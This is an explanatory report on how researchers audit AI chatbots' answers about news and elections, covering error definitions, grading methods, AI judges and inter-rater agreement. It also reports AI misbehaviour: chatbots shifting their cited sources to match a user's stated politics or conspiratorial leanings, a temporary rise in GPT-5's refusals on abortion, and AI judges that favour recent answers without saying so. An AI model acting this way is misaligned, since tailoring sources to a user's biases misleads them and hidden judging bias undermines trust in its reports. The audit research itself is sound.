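A sentence saying that the user liked a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. The sentence identifying the user as a Republican shifted those citations to the right, by about as much as replacing a left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. The sentence identifying the user as a Democrat had no clear effect, perhaps because the citations already leaned left. A sentence saying that the user distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about the integrity of the election raised the share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that cited the false or conspiratorial article from 24% to 54%. An answer can cite such an article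 without endorsing it, and OpenAI's three models never cited any of these articles.

Memory changed the sources much more in Hagar's study than in the Princeton audit, where it had almost no effect. The most likely explanation is that real memories seldom state a user's politics as bluntly as some of Hagar's sentences did. Two other sentences gave only an occupation, college professor or real estate broker, from which a model might have guessed the user's politics, and neither had a significant effect on the citations.

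Users can also say who they are in the question. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, combined 573 election questions with 22 variations, some of which added a phrase such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". They put the resulting 12,606 prompts to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that the project collected more than 16 million answers. Stating an identity changed every model's answers to some degree. In the initial comparison, Gemini models' answers changed most, followed by Claude's and then GPT's. The researchers don't expect real users to state their identity this way, and companies have since replaced the models, so that order is weak evidence about today's chatbots.

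### How results age

Companies can change a model without changing its name. In October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues used conversation openings from SpiralBench, an existing test whose creator had run the same openings through the API in August. ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, and roughly the reverse in October. The API name was "gpt-5-chat-latest" both times, and a name ending in "latest" usually points to the newest version. ChatGPT-4o barely changed between the two tests.

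The 2024 election study was designed to catch such changes. Cen and colleagues separated questions whose answers should stay the same throughout a campaign from those whose answers should follow events. They also queried some models without web access. These models cannot retrieve news, so a lasting change in their answers to the first kind of question suggests that the company has altered something. The study found both gradual drift and sudden shifts. Some coincided with announced updates, and others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but appeared across many questions.

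Kulp reports that answers about the candidates also changed after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate. The models associated Biden less with almost every trait except "incompetent". They associated Harris more with "charismatic", "compassionate" and "strategic", and Donald Trump more with "competent" and "trustworthy". Results from tests run only in early July would have been out of date by August. The researchers caution that the change of candidate did not necessarily cause these shifts.

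Metaxa and Engler argue that chatbots should be monitored continuously rather than audited once, because nobody can go back and test what a chatbot would have answered last month. Their system, AI Watchman, repeats the same queries on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion, which returned to normal a week later. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI reacted to the debate. An auditor who tested only that week would have mistaken the higher rate for GPT-5's normal behaviour.

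The LLM Election Observatory, an ongoing project, collects AI answers to a set of questions about the 2026 midterms and records the articles they cite. The questions range from how voters can stay informed to which party will win the Senate. Other researchers can reuse this material, and Hagar took all five questions from it, along with most of the search results, which came from answers collected on 1 and 20 September.

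The Algorithms+Elections Project names the Observatory as an example of audits with weak external validity. The criticism is fair if the aim is to describe what a particular voter sees. But leaving out personalisation is an advantage for tracking change, because a chatbot's memory of a real user grows from week to week, and its effects would be hard to separate from changes to the model.

Chara Podimata, who worked on the 2024 study, has since joined Adam Berinsky and Charles Stewart III in a project on how chatbots answer voters. The team thinks it is too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, according to Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

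Ordinary product releases make results outdated even faster than silent updates do. ISD's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out in September 2026, and by early October Hagar was testing Sonnet 5.5. An error rate for a replaced model is still useful as a historical record, or as one point in a trend if someone asks the new model the same questions.

### What an audit has to record

To repeat an audit, or to work out why a second one gave a different result, other researchers need to know the details below.

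| Detail | What to record |
|---|---|
| Access | App, website or API; the exact model name, with its date if it has one |
| Account | Free or paid; new or in regular use; memory on or off |
| Settings | Web search on or off; reasoning effort; the system prompt, if known |
| Time and place | Date and time of each question; country or state it came from |
| Conversation | Full text of each prompt; new chat or continued one; number of runs |
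| Answer | Full text with all links, including refusals |

It is easy to record a model name that doesn't identify the version tested. Wang and colleagues used two API models, "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05" and "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", and only the first name identifies a dated version. Saving the full answers matters most in the long run, because once a company withdraws a model, other researchers can't collect new answers but can still regrade the old ones.

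A company may send different users to different models without telling them, or test a change on a fraction of accounts. Wang and colleagues could hold the network and subscription type constant, but they could not rule out such hidden experiments. They also point out that the companies' terms of service may restrict automated use of the websites. An auditor who wants to know what app users see may therefore have to copy and paste by hand, as Kirgis's assistants did, which limits the number of questions.

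## What counts as a factual error

Other researchers can regrade a saved answer years later, but the result depends on what they count as wrong. A false claim is a checkable statement that was untrue when the chatbot made it. The answer in the Franklin example contains a false claim because the chatbot said that nobody can register after 20 October, although people can register in person until election day.

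If the chatbot had given 13 October as the online deadline, its statement would have been outdated, because the law changed in the spring. An outdated statement is a false claim that used to be true, and a grader who only compares the answer with its source may miss it. In an example from EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), Copilot said in 2025 that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. The answer matched the 2023 Canadian news story it cited, but Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the total to 32.

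Now suppose the chatbot had given the right online deadline and left out its last sentence. Everything it said would have been true, but a reader could still have concluded that registration ended on 20 October. This is a misleading omission. In a real case from the toolkit, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or about 11%. The source said that researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219, so the share was 25 out of 29, or 86%. (ChatGPT also described all 219 events as analysed, which is false, so an omission and a false claim can be hard to separate.)

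Finally, some auditors fail an answer if it has either a factual error or another problem, such as missing sources or an opinionated tone. An answer can then fail even if all its facts are right.

Graders can also put the same sentence in different categories. When the Canadian broadcaster Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot replied that they matched those of America's trading partners. That was the White House's explanation, and several economists had refuted it. The toolkit lists the answer as an opinion presented as fact, but a fact-checker might reasonably have called it a false claim.

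### How NewsBench finds false claims

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), Forum AI's audit, reports errors both by claim and by answer. Its 3,135 prompts include 1,500 from Reddit, other social media and forums. Experts wrote another 750, partly to probe rare but serious failures, and the remaining 885 were synthetic, added to fill gaps in coverage or balance the set politically. About a third of all the prompts concerned current events.

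Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every prompt, in the versions available on 10 May 2026. The researchers used the API, made web search available and set the reasoning effort to high. In the system prompt, they told the models to answer accurately and concisely and to say when they were uncertain. The results may not hold for the free apps because of this setup, and newer models have since replaced all four.

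A language model first lists everything in an answer that might be verifiable, and a filter keeps the statements that make sense on their own, are specific enough to check, assert only one thing and faithfully reflect the answer. An AI judge built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 then marks each remaining claim true or false. The judge sees the original prompt, the full answer and its date, and can search the web. It is instructed to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and to count ambiguous claims and matters of legitimate disagreement as true.

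Giving the chatbot the benefit of the doubt lowers the error rate. Splitting true sentences into smaller claims also lowers it, because this adds true claims to the total without adding false ones, but the answer-level rate stays the same. A misleading omission can go uncounted because the missing fact never appears on the list of claims.

The judge makes mistakes too, and even the human experts agreed only moderately on which claims were false. Wilde and colleagues found that the judge tends to reject claims that experts accept, although many of those rejections turned out to be defensible. Because one rejected claim fails the whole answer, a judge that wrongly rejected 1% of true claims would fail about 16% of flawless answers with 17 claims. GPT-5.5 also helped to grade its own answers. Web searches should catch some of its misconceptions, but a model that relied on an outdated page when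 answering may rely on it again when judging. ChatGPT's lead in the results below is large, and I would want a judge from another company to confirm its size.

### The same errors counted two ways

The false-claim rate below is the average share of an answer's claims that the judge marked false. The last column comes from a formula explained after the table.

| Model | Claims per answer | False-claim rate | Answers with a false claim | Predicted by the formula |
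|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.86 | 0.85% | 8.9% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.47 | 3.07% | 24.6% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.00 | 3.62% | 42.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.03 | 4.30% | 41.1% | 53% |

About 96% of the claims in a typical Claude answer were right, yet 41% of Claude's answers contained an error. The ranking also depends on whether errors are counted by claim or by answer. Claude did worst by claim, but Grok did worst by answer because it made about two more claims per answer and so had more chances to get one wrong. The gap between them by answer is 1.8 points, which could plausibly be due to chance.

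If every claim has the same probability p of being false, and errors are independent of each other, the probability that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For Claude, this gives 1 − 0.957^17.03, or about 53%. The observed figure was 41.1%, and the figures for the other three models were also lower than the formula predicts.

One likely reason is that errors cluster. A chatbot that relies on the wrong page may repeat several wrong facts from it in one answer and make no errors in another, so the same number of errors affects fewer answers. Multiplying Claude's false-claim rate by its average number of claims gives roughly 0.73 false claims per answer. If errors were independent, a flawed answer would contain about 1.4 false claims on average, but the observed share of flawed answers implies about 1.8.

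Differences in answer length also lower the observed share of answers with an error, even if errors are independent. Suppose half of Claude's answers had 4 claims and the other half had 30, for an average of 17. If each claim had a 4.3% chance of being wrong, about 16% of the short answers and 73% of the long ones would contain an error. That is 45% of all answers, compared with 53% if every answer had 17 claims.

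The way Wilde and colleagues average their results may add to the gap. They calculate the percentage of false claims in each answer and then average those percentages, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. If one answer has 1 false claim out of 4 and another has 1 out of 36, the percentages average about 14%, but only 5% of all 40 claims are false. NewsBench's false-claim rate could therefore be higher or lower than the claim-level error rate defined earlier. Measuring how much each explanation contributes to the gap would require examining the individual answers.

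The claim-level rate better suits a reader who takes a single fact from an answer, while a reader who relies on the whole answer needs the answer-level rate. A chatbot could lower its answer-level rate just by making fewer claims. If Grok made only as many claims per answer as Gemini, its predicted answer-level rate would fall from 50% to 34% without any improvement in its accuracy. A chatbot could also lower its claim-level rate by padding its answers with safe facts.

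Neither rate measures how serious the errors are. Forum AI found many small mistakes about finance, such as a share price that was off by a few dollars. It also found that Gemini had put the 2026 rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums under the Affordable Care Act at 65–67%, when the approved average was about 22%. Each counts as one false claim, but the premium error is much more likely to affect someone's decisions.

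### How the EBU and BBC graded answers

In the study by the EBU and the BBC, journalists judged how serious the issues in each answer were, rather than counting claims. They rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, a significant issue was one that could materially mislead the reader.

The 22 broadcasters worked in 14 languages but all used the same 30 core questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" The questions came from real searches by the public, and the organisers chose those that the most broadcasters had covered, regardless of difficulty. They had to settle the list well in advance, so it included few questions about fast-moving stories.

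Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters put the questions to the free consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, starting a new chat for each question. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity offered no choice of model. Every prompt began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible." Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks during the test.

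271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to the core questions and 353 answers to optional questions on local and national news. The headline figures cover only the core questions. The organisers hid the assistants' names, but the journalists may have recognised some by their style, since Copilot's answers tended to be short and Perplexity's often had long lists of links. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. Staff then rechecked every issue marked significant. This would have removed some unfair marks but not found errors the journalists had missed.

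EBU reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20%, missing context at 14%, and opinions presented as facts at 6%. These percentages add up to more than 45% because many answers had several faults. Among answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 6% added opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster.

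### What the 45% contains

The EBU's counts for each assistant give a different picture from the overall figure:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |

Gemini had by far the most answers with a significant issue but the fewest with a significant factual error. The accuracy column leaves out misquotations, which the journalists graded separately. With those included, all four assistants have error rates between 18% and 22%, so Gemini was about as accurate as the others, and its poor overall score came from problems with sourcing.

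Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to verify, such as crediting a broadcaster without linking to it. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The EBU suggests that the opening request may have caused this, because Gemini seemed to comply by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. Few ordinary users start a question that way, so Gemini's 76% may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. The other three assistants averaged 34%.

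The title of the EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) is misleading. It puts the rate of misrepresentation at 45%, but that figure includes faults such as missing links, which prevent the reader from checking an answer but don't misrepresent the news. Among answers that used a participating broadcaster as a source, 15% misrepresented its content through a significant inaccuracy. That figure is closer to what the title describes, although it leaves out some other kinds of misrepresentation, such as attributing a politician's opinion to the broadcaster.

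How serious an error must be to count affects the error rate as much as which kinds of fault are included. Leaving misquotations aside, 17% of answers had a significant factual error, and 48% had either a significant error or a minor inaccuracy. NewsBench found a false claim in about 30% of its answers, but it has no threshold for seriousness, so its figure is not directly comparable with either. The two studies also used different questions and models, so their figures cannot show whether chatbots became more or less accurate between 2025 and 2026.

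Shorter answers can avoid some false claims but leave out context. Copilot had the most trouble with context, and the Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot's answers were the shortest. An audit that only checked claims would not count these omissions.

The type of question also made a large difference. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The trade war question requires judgment and the facts kept changing, while the World Cup question has a short answer that had been settled for years.

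The share of answers with a significant issue also varied between broadcasters, from 26% to 67%, and the share with a significant accuracy issue ranged from 8% to 40%. Each broadcaster's set had only about 120 answers, which gives a margin of error of roughly nine points, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. Assistants may be worse in some languages, and some journalists may have been stricter than others. The EBU warns that it did not design the study to separate these causes.

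### Comparison with the first BBC study

In a smaller study in December 2024, the BBC had put 100 news questions to the same four assistants. Tobitt (2025), in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*, reports that BBC journalists with expertise in each topic found significant issues in 51% of the answers and at least some issues in about nine out of ten. In one serious error, Gemini answered that the NHS advises smokers not to use vaping to quit, when the NHS recommends it.

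To see whether the assistants had improved, the EBU compared those results with the BBC's own part of the second study. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. The margin of error on that 14-point fall is about eight points, or somewhat more after allowing for several answers to each question, so the fall is probably not just chance. It is less clear that accuracy improved, because the share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%, which is within the margin of error.

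Even if the fall is real, the assistants may not have improved. The second set of questions covered fewer fast-moving stories, which probably made it easier. But the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first study and free ones in the second, which may have made the later results worse. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, and its accuracy did not improve.

OpenAI responded to the first study in February 2025 with a statement to the BBC. The company said that it helps users find good journalism through summaries, quotes, links and attribution. In the passage quoted by DW, a German broadcaster that also took part in the second study, the company doesn't address how often ChatGPT fails to do this.

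When the second study came out in October 2025, the EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure in July. The answers behind that figure were more than a year old by then, and OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model before the study was published.

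### How Forum AI reached 90%

Forum AI's 90% figure for flawed answers about the US midterm elections is also a composite. The company counts an answer as flawed if it has any one of three problems: a factual error, a partisan lean or a state-controlled source.

*Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Star, reports the share of answers with factual errors separately. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained at least one, as did nearly 52% of Grok's. So about 54% of all the election answers, or three-fifths of those Forum AI called flawed, failed the composite test without containing a factual error.

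Those 54% must have failed on political lean, on sources or on both. Across all NewsBench subjects, almost a quarter of answers failed the neutrality test and about 15% cited a state-controlled outlet. Even if no answer had both faults, that comes to only about 40%. Either these faults were much more common in answers about elections, or the test of sources was broader than Forum AI's description suggests. The Bloomberg story calls the third test "source selection", which could also cover other unsuitable sources. More than 45% of all answers cited at least one commercial source, so counting even some of those as failures could raise the failure rate considerably.

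A voter who hears that 90% of answers are flawed may well assume that 90% contain factual errors. The 36% figure is a better guide to the rate of factual errors, although it too includes minor ones and comes from prompts that Forum AI partly designed to expose weaknesses. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data and that it trains Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth. The other three companies did not comment.

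## How answers are checked against the truth

Once auditors have agreed on what counts as an error, they need a way to check whether a statement is true. They can compare it with an answer key, often taken from a news article, or give it to a human fact-checker who can search for evidence. They can also use an AI judge with either an answer key or web search.

Suppose a change in the law moved the close of online registration in Franklin from 13 October to 20 October, and a chatbot gives the new date. Checking this against an answer key takes a second, but the correct answer will fail if the key comes from a newspaper article that still gives the old date. A fact-checker would probably find the new date on the state's website. That takes longer, and a hurried fact-checker may stop at the first page that seems to answer the question. An AI judge can check thousands of statements overnight,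 but if it doesn't search and its training text predates the change, it may treat the old date as correct.

### Why the date has to be fixed

Graders need to judge an answer by the facts on the day the chatbot gave it. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined questions whose answers change over time, drawn from five widely used test sets released between 2017 and 2023. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions no longer matched what a web search found, though these figures are approximate because the search was right only about 90% of the time. One answer key still listed China as the world's most populous country, so a model that answered "India" would be marked wrong.

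Outdated answer keys penalize models with up-to-date knowledge the most. GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17–24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the question set. For Llama 2, an older model, the range was 9–15%.

News can change within hours, so Wilde and colleagues gave NewsBench's fact-checkers the date of each answer. Anyone who regrades saved answers a year later has to reconstruct what was known on that date, which is much easier if the original auditor also saved the evidence.

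### A test on same-day news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on BBC stories in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. They accounted for timing by asking about each day's news on the same day. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected the top 15 stories a day from each of six BBC services: US and Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model turned the stories into 25 questions per service per day. Each chatbot answered all 2,100 questions, producing 12,600 results in total.

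Each question stated the date and asked for a concrete detail, such as a figure, a place or a quote. It had five options, and the wrong ones included numbers close to the correct one and facts about the wrong person. The researchers used the API with each company's own web search turned on, so the chatbot apps might have done somewhat better or worse.

| Model | All six services | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
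| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% |
| Average | 88.1% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and also came first. A model may do better on questions in its own phrasing, even when every chatbot gets the same questions. Suzgun and colleagues estimate that any effect on the top scores is within about one point. Gemini 3 Flash led Grok 4 by 0.6 points, or about 13 questions out of 2,100, so it is unclear which was better.

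Every model did worst in Hindi. Average accuracy on the other five services was between 88.9% and 91.3%, so working outside English doesn't by itself explain the gap. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but often failed to find the Hindi article, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Sending the queries from servers in the United States may have widened the gap by favouring English pages. The mix of stories may also have contributed, because BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education news, which the chatbots found harder in every language, but Hindi still trailed on education stories alone.

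### What the options and the search contributed

The 16 to 17 point drop in accuracy without answer options comes from a smaller test. On 6 April 2026, the researchers asked the chatbots one day's questions both with and without the options and compared 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with the options and 70.2–71.1% without them, depending on which of three AI judges graded the answers.

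Suzgun and colleagues state that the models ranked the same with and without answer options, but the figures on their project page, *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, show some differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with options (93.3%) and fourth without them (75–77%), behind Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. With 150 questions, a gap of a few points between leading models could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini came fifth and sixth both times, by wider margins. Gemini 3 Pro came first both times, but its results covered only 100 questions, with none in Hindi or French, because of gaps in the records.

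The researchers also turned off web search for four of the chatbots on the US and Canada questions. Accuracy fell by between 31 percentage points (GPT-5) and 46 percentage points (Grok 4). Grok 4 went from getting about one of 25 questions wrong each day to getting about twelve wrong.

Without search, the four models still scored between 51% and 61%, which is surprisingly high for news that broke after their training ended. Blind guessing among five options would give 20%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, it will score

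k + (1 − k)/5,

so a score of 56% implies that it knew 45% of them. Some questions did ask about older background, such as which government department houses India's foreign intelligence service. But a model can also rule out implausible options without knowing the answer. That probably raised the scores in the main test too, which would help explain why accuracy fell when the options were removed.

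### Why the chatbots failed

The three AI judges that sorted the wrong answers by cause used eight categories, listed here with simplified labels.

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found no relevant or sufficient material (retrieval failure) | 38.8% |
| Used a related source with different details (source divergence) | 32.7% |
| Found the right information but gave a malformed answer | 9.2% |
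| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, body or place | 4.5% |
| Misread the right source | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or used outdated information | 1.8% |
| Dropped or misapplied a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The judges all chose the same category for only 54.5% of the errors. For another 9.4%, each judge chose a different category, and a fixed order of priority decided the result. The smaller percentages are therefore rough, but the top two categories together make up 71.5%, so it is fairly safe to conclude that most errors arose from the search for sources.

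Automatic scoring counts some malformed answers as ordinary errors even though they would not have much misled someone who read the whole answer. In the question about India's intelligence service, GPT-5 correctly explained that the service belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, which was option D, but gave A as its final answer.

### When a good source disagrees with the key

Answers are harder to judge when sources disagree. On the question about India's share of merchant seafarers, GPT-5 answered 10%, in line with English-language maritime reports, but was marked wrong because the BBC Hindi article said 7%.

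Whether this is an error depends on what the user wanted. The question did not mention the BBC, and 10% with a link is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to know how many seafarers are Indian. If the user has just read the BBC article and wants to check it, the best answer would give both figures and try to explain the difference, but a multiple-choice test doesn't allow such an answer. Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "smart wrong" and accept that many would be defensible as general knowledge.

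In some cases, the chatbot may have been closer to the truth than the answer key. A BBC article said that the television drama *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers over its run. Grok 4 found the average for each season on Wikipedia, calculated an overall average of 4.95 million and chose five million, which was marked wrong. The researchers corrected four faulty entries in the key but acknowledge that some questions with rounded or ambiguous figures remain.

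In the published counts, source divergence accounts for 490 of the 12,600 results. Counting all 490 answers as correct would raise overall accuracy from 88.1% to 92.0% and accuracy in Hindi from 79.3% to about 87%. The gap between Hindi and the other services would shrink from about 11 points to about 6. The true effect must be smaller, because many of the 490 answers were wrong. For example, some gave figures for crude oil imports when the question was about all imports.

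An auditor can avoid much of this ambiguity by naming the source in the question. One of the Russian questions began "According to the BBC article", which makes the article the right standard by definition. But few users ask questions that way. An auditor can also check each fact against a second good source beforehand and drop the questions on which the sources differ.

### Questions with a false premise

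For a separate test, Gemini 3 Flash altered one detail in each of 100 English-language questions taken from four days of US and Canada news. An altered question might credit a statistic to the wrong organisation or confuse the victims of an avalanche with the survivors. The researchers added a sixth option for declining to answer, such as "insufficient information" or "none of the above". They excluded GPT-4o mini from the test because it was already weak, and Gemini 3 Flash because it had written the questions.

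| Model | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy with a false premise | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5's 19% is close to the 17% expected from random guessing among six options. One question was about the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, who had just died at 84, but his name had been replaced with that of his son, Jesse Jackson Jr., who is alive. The question asked for the son's birth name, and GPT-5 replied that it was Jesse Louis Jackson Jr. That reply contains no false claim, so a fact-checker working claim by claim might pass it, but the user would still believe that the son had died.

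The last two columns rank the chatbots differently. Claude noticed 78 of the false premises but got only 46 answers right, so in at least 32 cases it noticed the problem and still chose the wrong option. If it passed on its doubts, those answers would probably have served a real user better than the score suggests. Grok 4 must have chosen the right option at least 11 times without noticing anything wrong. The researchers credit its search for finding the facts anyway. When the right option was to decline, Grok 4 may also have chosen it because it found nothing that matched the question.

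With 100 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of up to ten points, so the test can distinguish Grok 4 from GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro from Claude. The alterations were also deliberately subtle. Suzgun and colleagues describe the results as suggestive rather than a direct measure of how chatbots behave in everyday use.

Making chatbots challenge more questions would not necessarily make them more accurate. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that weak checking of premises makes a model worse at answering questions in general. A chatbot that challenged every question would score very well on a test containing only questions with false premises, so auditors need to include ordinary questions too, as this test did.

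### How far fact-checkers agree

A fact-checker who is free to search isn't tied to one article, but another fact-checker may reach a different verdict. Auditors often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

The agreement score is 1 if the graders always agree and about 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) gives 0.80 as the conventional threshold for good agreement.

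Suppose two fact-checkers each grade ten claims. They both call seven true and one false, and they disagree about the other two, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. Of their 20 verdicts, 16 are "true" and 4 are "false". Two verdicts drawn at random from the 20 will differ with probability

2 × (16 × 4)/(20 × 19) ≈ 0.34,

so alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.34, or about 0.41. The fact-checkers agreed on 80% of the claims, but because both said "true" most of the time, they would often have agreed by luck.

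If they had instead agreed that four claims were true and four were false, and disagreed about two, agreement would still be 80%, but the expected disagreement would be about 0.53 and alpha would be 0.62. Alpha therefore tends to be low when errors are rare, even if the graders are careful.

In the final test of NewsBench, specialists with fact-checking experience judged about 300 claims from chatbot answers as true or false. Their alpha was only 0.39 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.51). About a fifth of the claims were false, so two graders with this alpha would agree about 80% of the time.

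The specialists had also recorded their reasoning, which showed that they mostly agreed on the facts and disagreed about how strict to be. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Many governments have said so, but nobody had an exact count, so one reasonable grader might accept "most" where another would not. Senior experts settled the disagreements to give each claim a single verdict, but a different panel might have applied a stricter or looser standard.

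Agreement among graders also doesn't prove that they are right, since they can all miss the same error. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports from their own fields, and mixed in test claims whose answers were already known. Four-fifths of the test claims contained a planted error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, so they must have missed between about a quarter and a half of the planted errors.

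The specialists did much better when they didn't have to find all the evidence themselves. In later rounds, an AI system challenged existing verdicts and supplied evidence, and the specialists decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Most news claims are simpler than these scientific claims, which could take hours to check. But a fact-checker with hundreds of news claims to get through may also miss errors because there isn't time to find all the evidence.

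### How reliable AI judges are

NewsBench's AI judge agreed with the experts on about 74% of the test claims. It was too strict, and the published averages imply that it rejected roughly a quarter of the claims the experts had accepted. It cannot have been nearly that strict in the audit itself, where it marked fewer than 1% of GPT-5.5's claims false, so the test claims were presumably much harder than average.

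A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had rejected and the experts had accepted. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One chatbot, for instance, had written that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Wilde and colleagues conclude that about 85% of all the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible. This figure is generous because it includes ambiguous claims, which their own rule was to mark true.

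AI judges can be too strict even when they are given an official answer to compare against. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI judge and human graders agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. In nearly all the disagreements, the humans accepted an answer that the judge rejected, sometimes because it was right but not specific enough. GPT-4o scored 72% with the human graders and 62% with the AI judge.

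A similar bias could account for part of the 16–17 point fall in the BBC test, since only AI judges graded the answers given without options. The three judges were told to accept paraphrases and close rounding, and all three agreed on 94.7% of the answers. But they could also agree because they were all too strict in the same way, and no human had checked a sample. One judge, Gemini 3 Pro, also graded its own answers.

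Rounding often causes problems in checking. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), one AI judge marked claims false if they involved any rounding, until the researchers changed its instructions.

A more serious problem for news is that AI judges may not follow the key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that they often depart from it when it conflicts with what they learned in training. With Franklin's new deadline, such a judge could mark a chatbot's up-to-date answer wrong.

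According to *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), AI judges favour answers labelled as recent but rarely say so in their explanations, so reading the explanations is not enough to rule out this bias. A judge still needs to know an answer's date to grade it fairly, so an auditor who compares chatbots should collect their answers on the same day.

How reliable an AI judge appears also depends on whose labels the auditor compares it with. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three AI judges agreed with one person on 90–95% of claims and with another on 80–90%. The two people had mostly labelled different claims, so either the second person's claims were harder to judge or the two had different standards.

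Sometimes an AI judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other. For *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), five people graded 30 answers about contested history and agreed only moderately. The AI judges' majority verdict matched the human majority 86% of the time. Using majorities makes agreement more likely, because it removes some individual quirks on both sides.

### Checking a summary against its article

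Checking is much easier when the grader has the source and only has to decide whether the text matches it. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) checked the summaries that web browsers now offer of the page a user is reading in this way. In February and March 2026, they had Chrome (which uses Gemini), Edge (which uses Copilot) and Perplexity's Comet each summarise 13,777 political articles from 15 US news outlets, for a total of 41,331 summaries.

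GPT-5.5 split each summary into sentences and labelled each sentence as supported by the article, contradicted by it, or impossible to verify from it. On a sample of 880 sentences, its labels matched human ones 94% of the time, compared with about 81% if it had labelled every sentence "supported". Two people who independently labelled 269 of the sentences agreed on 87% before discussing their differences.

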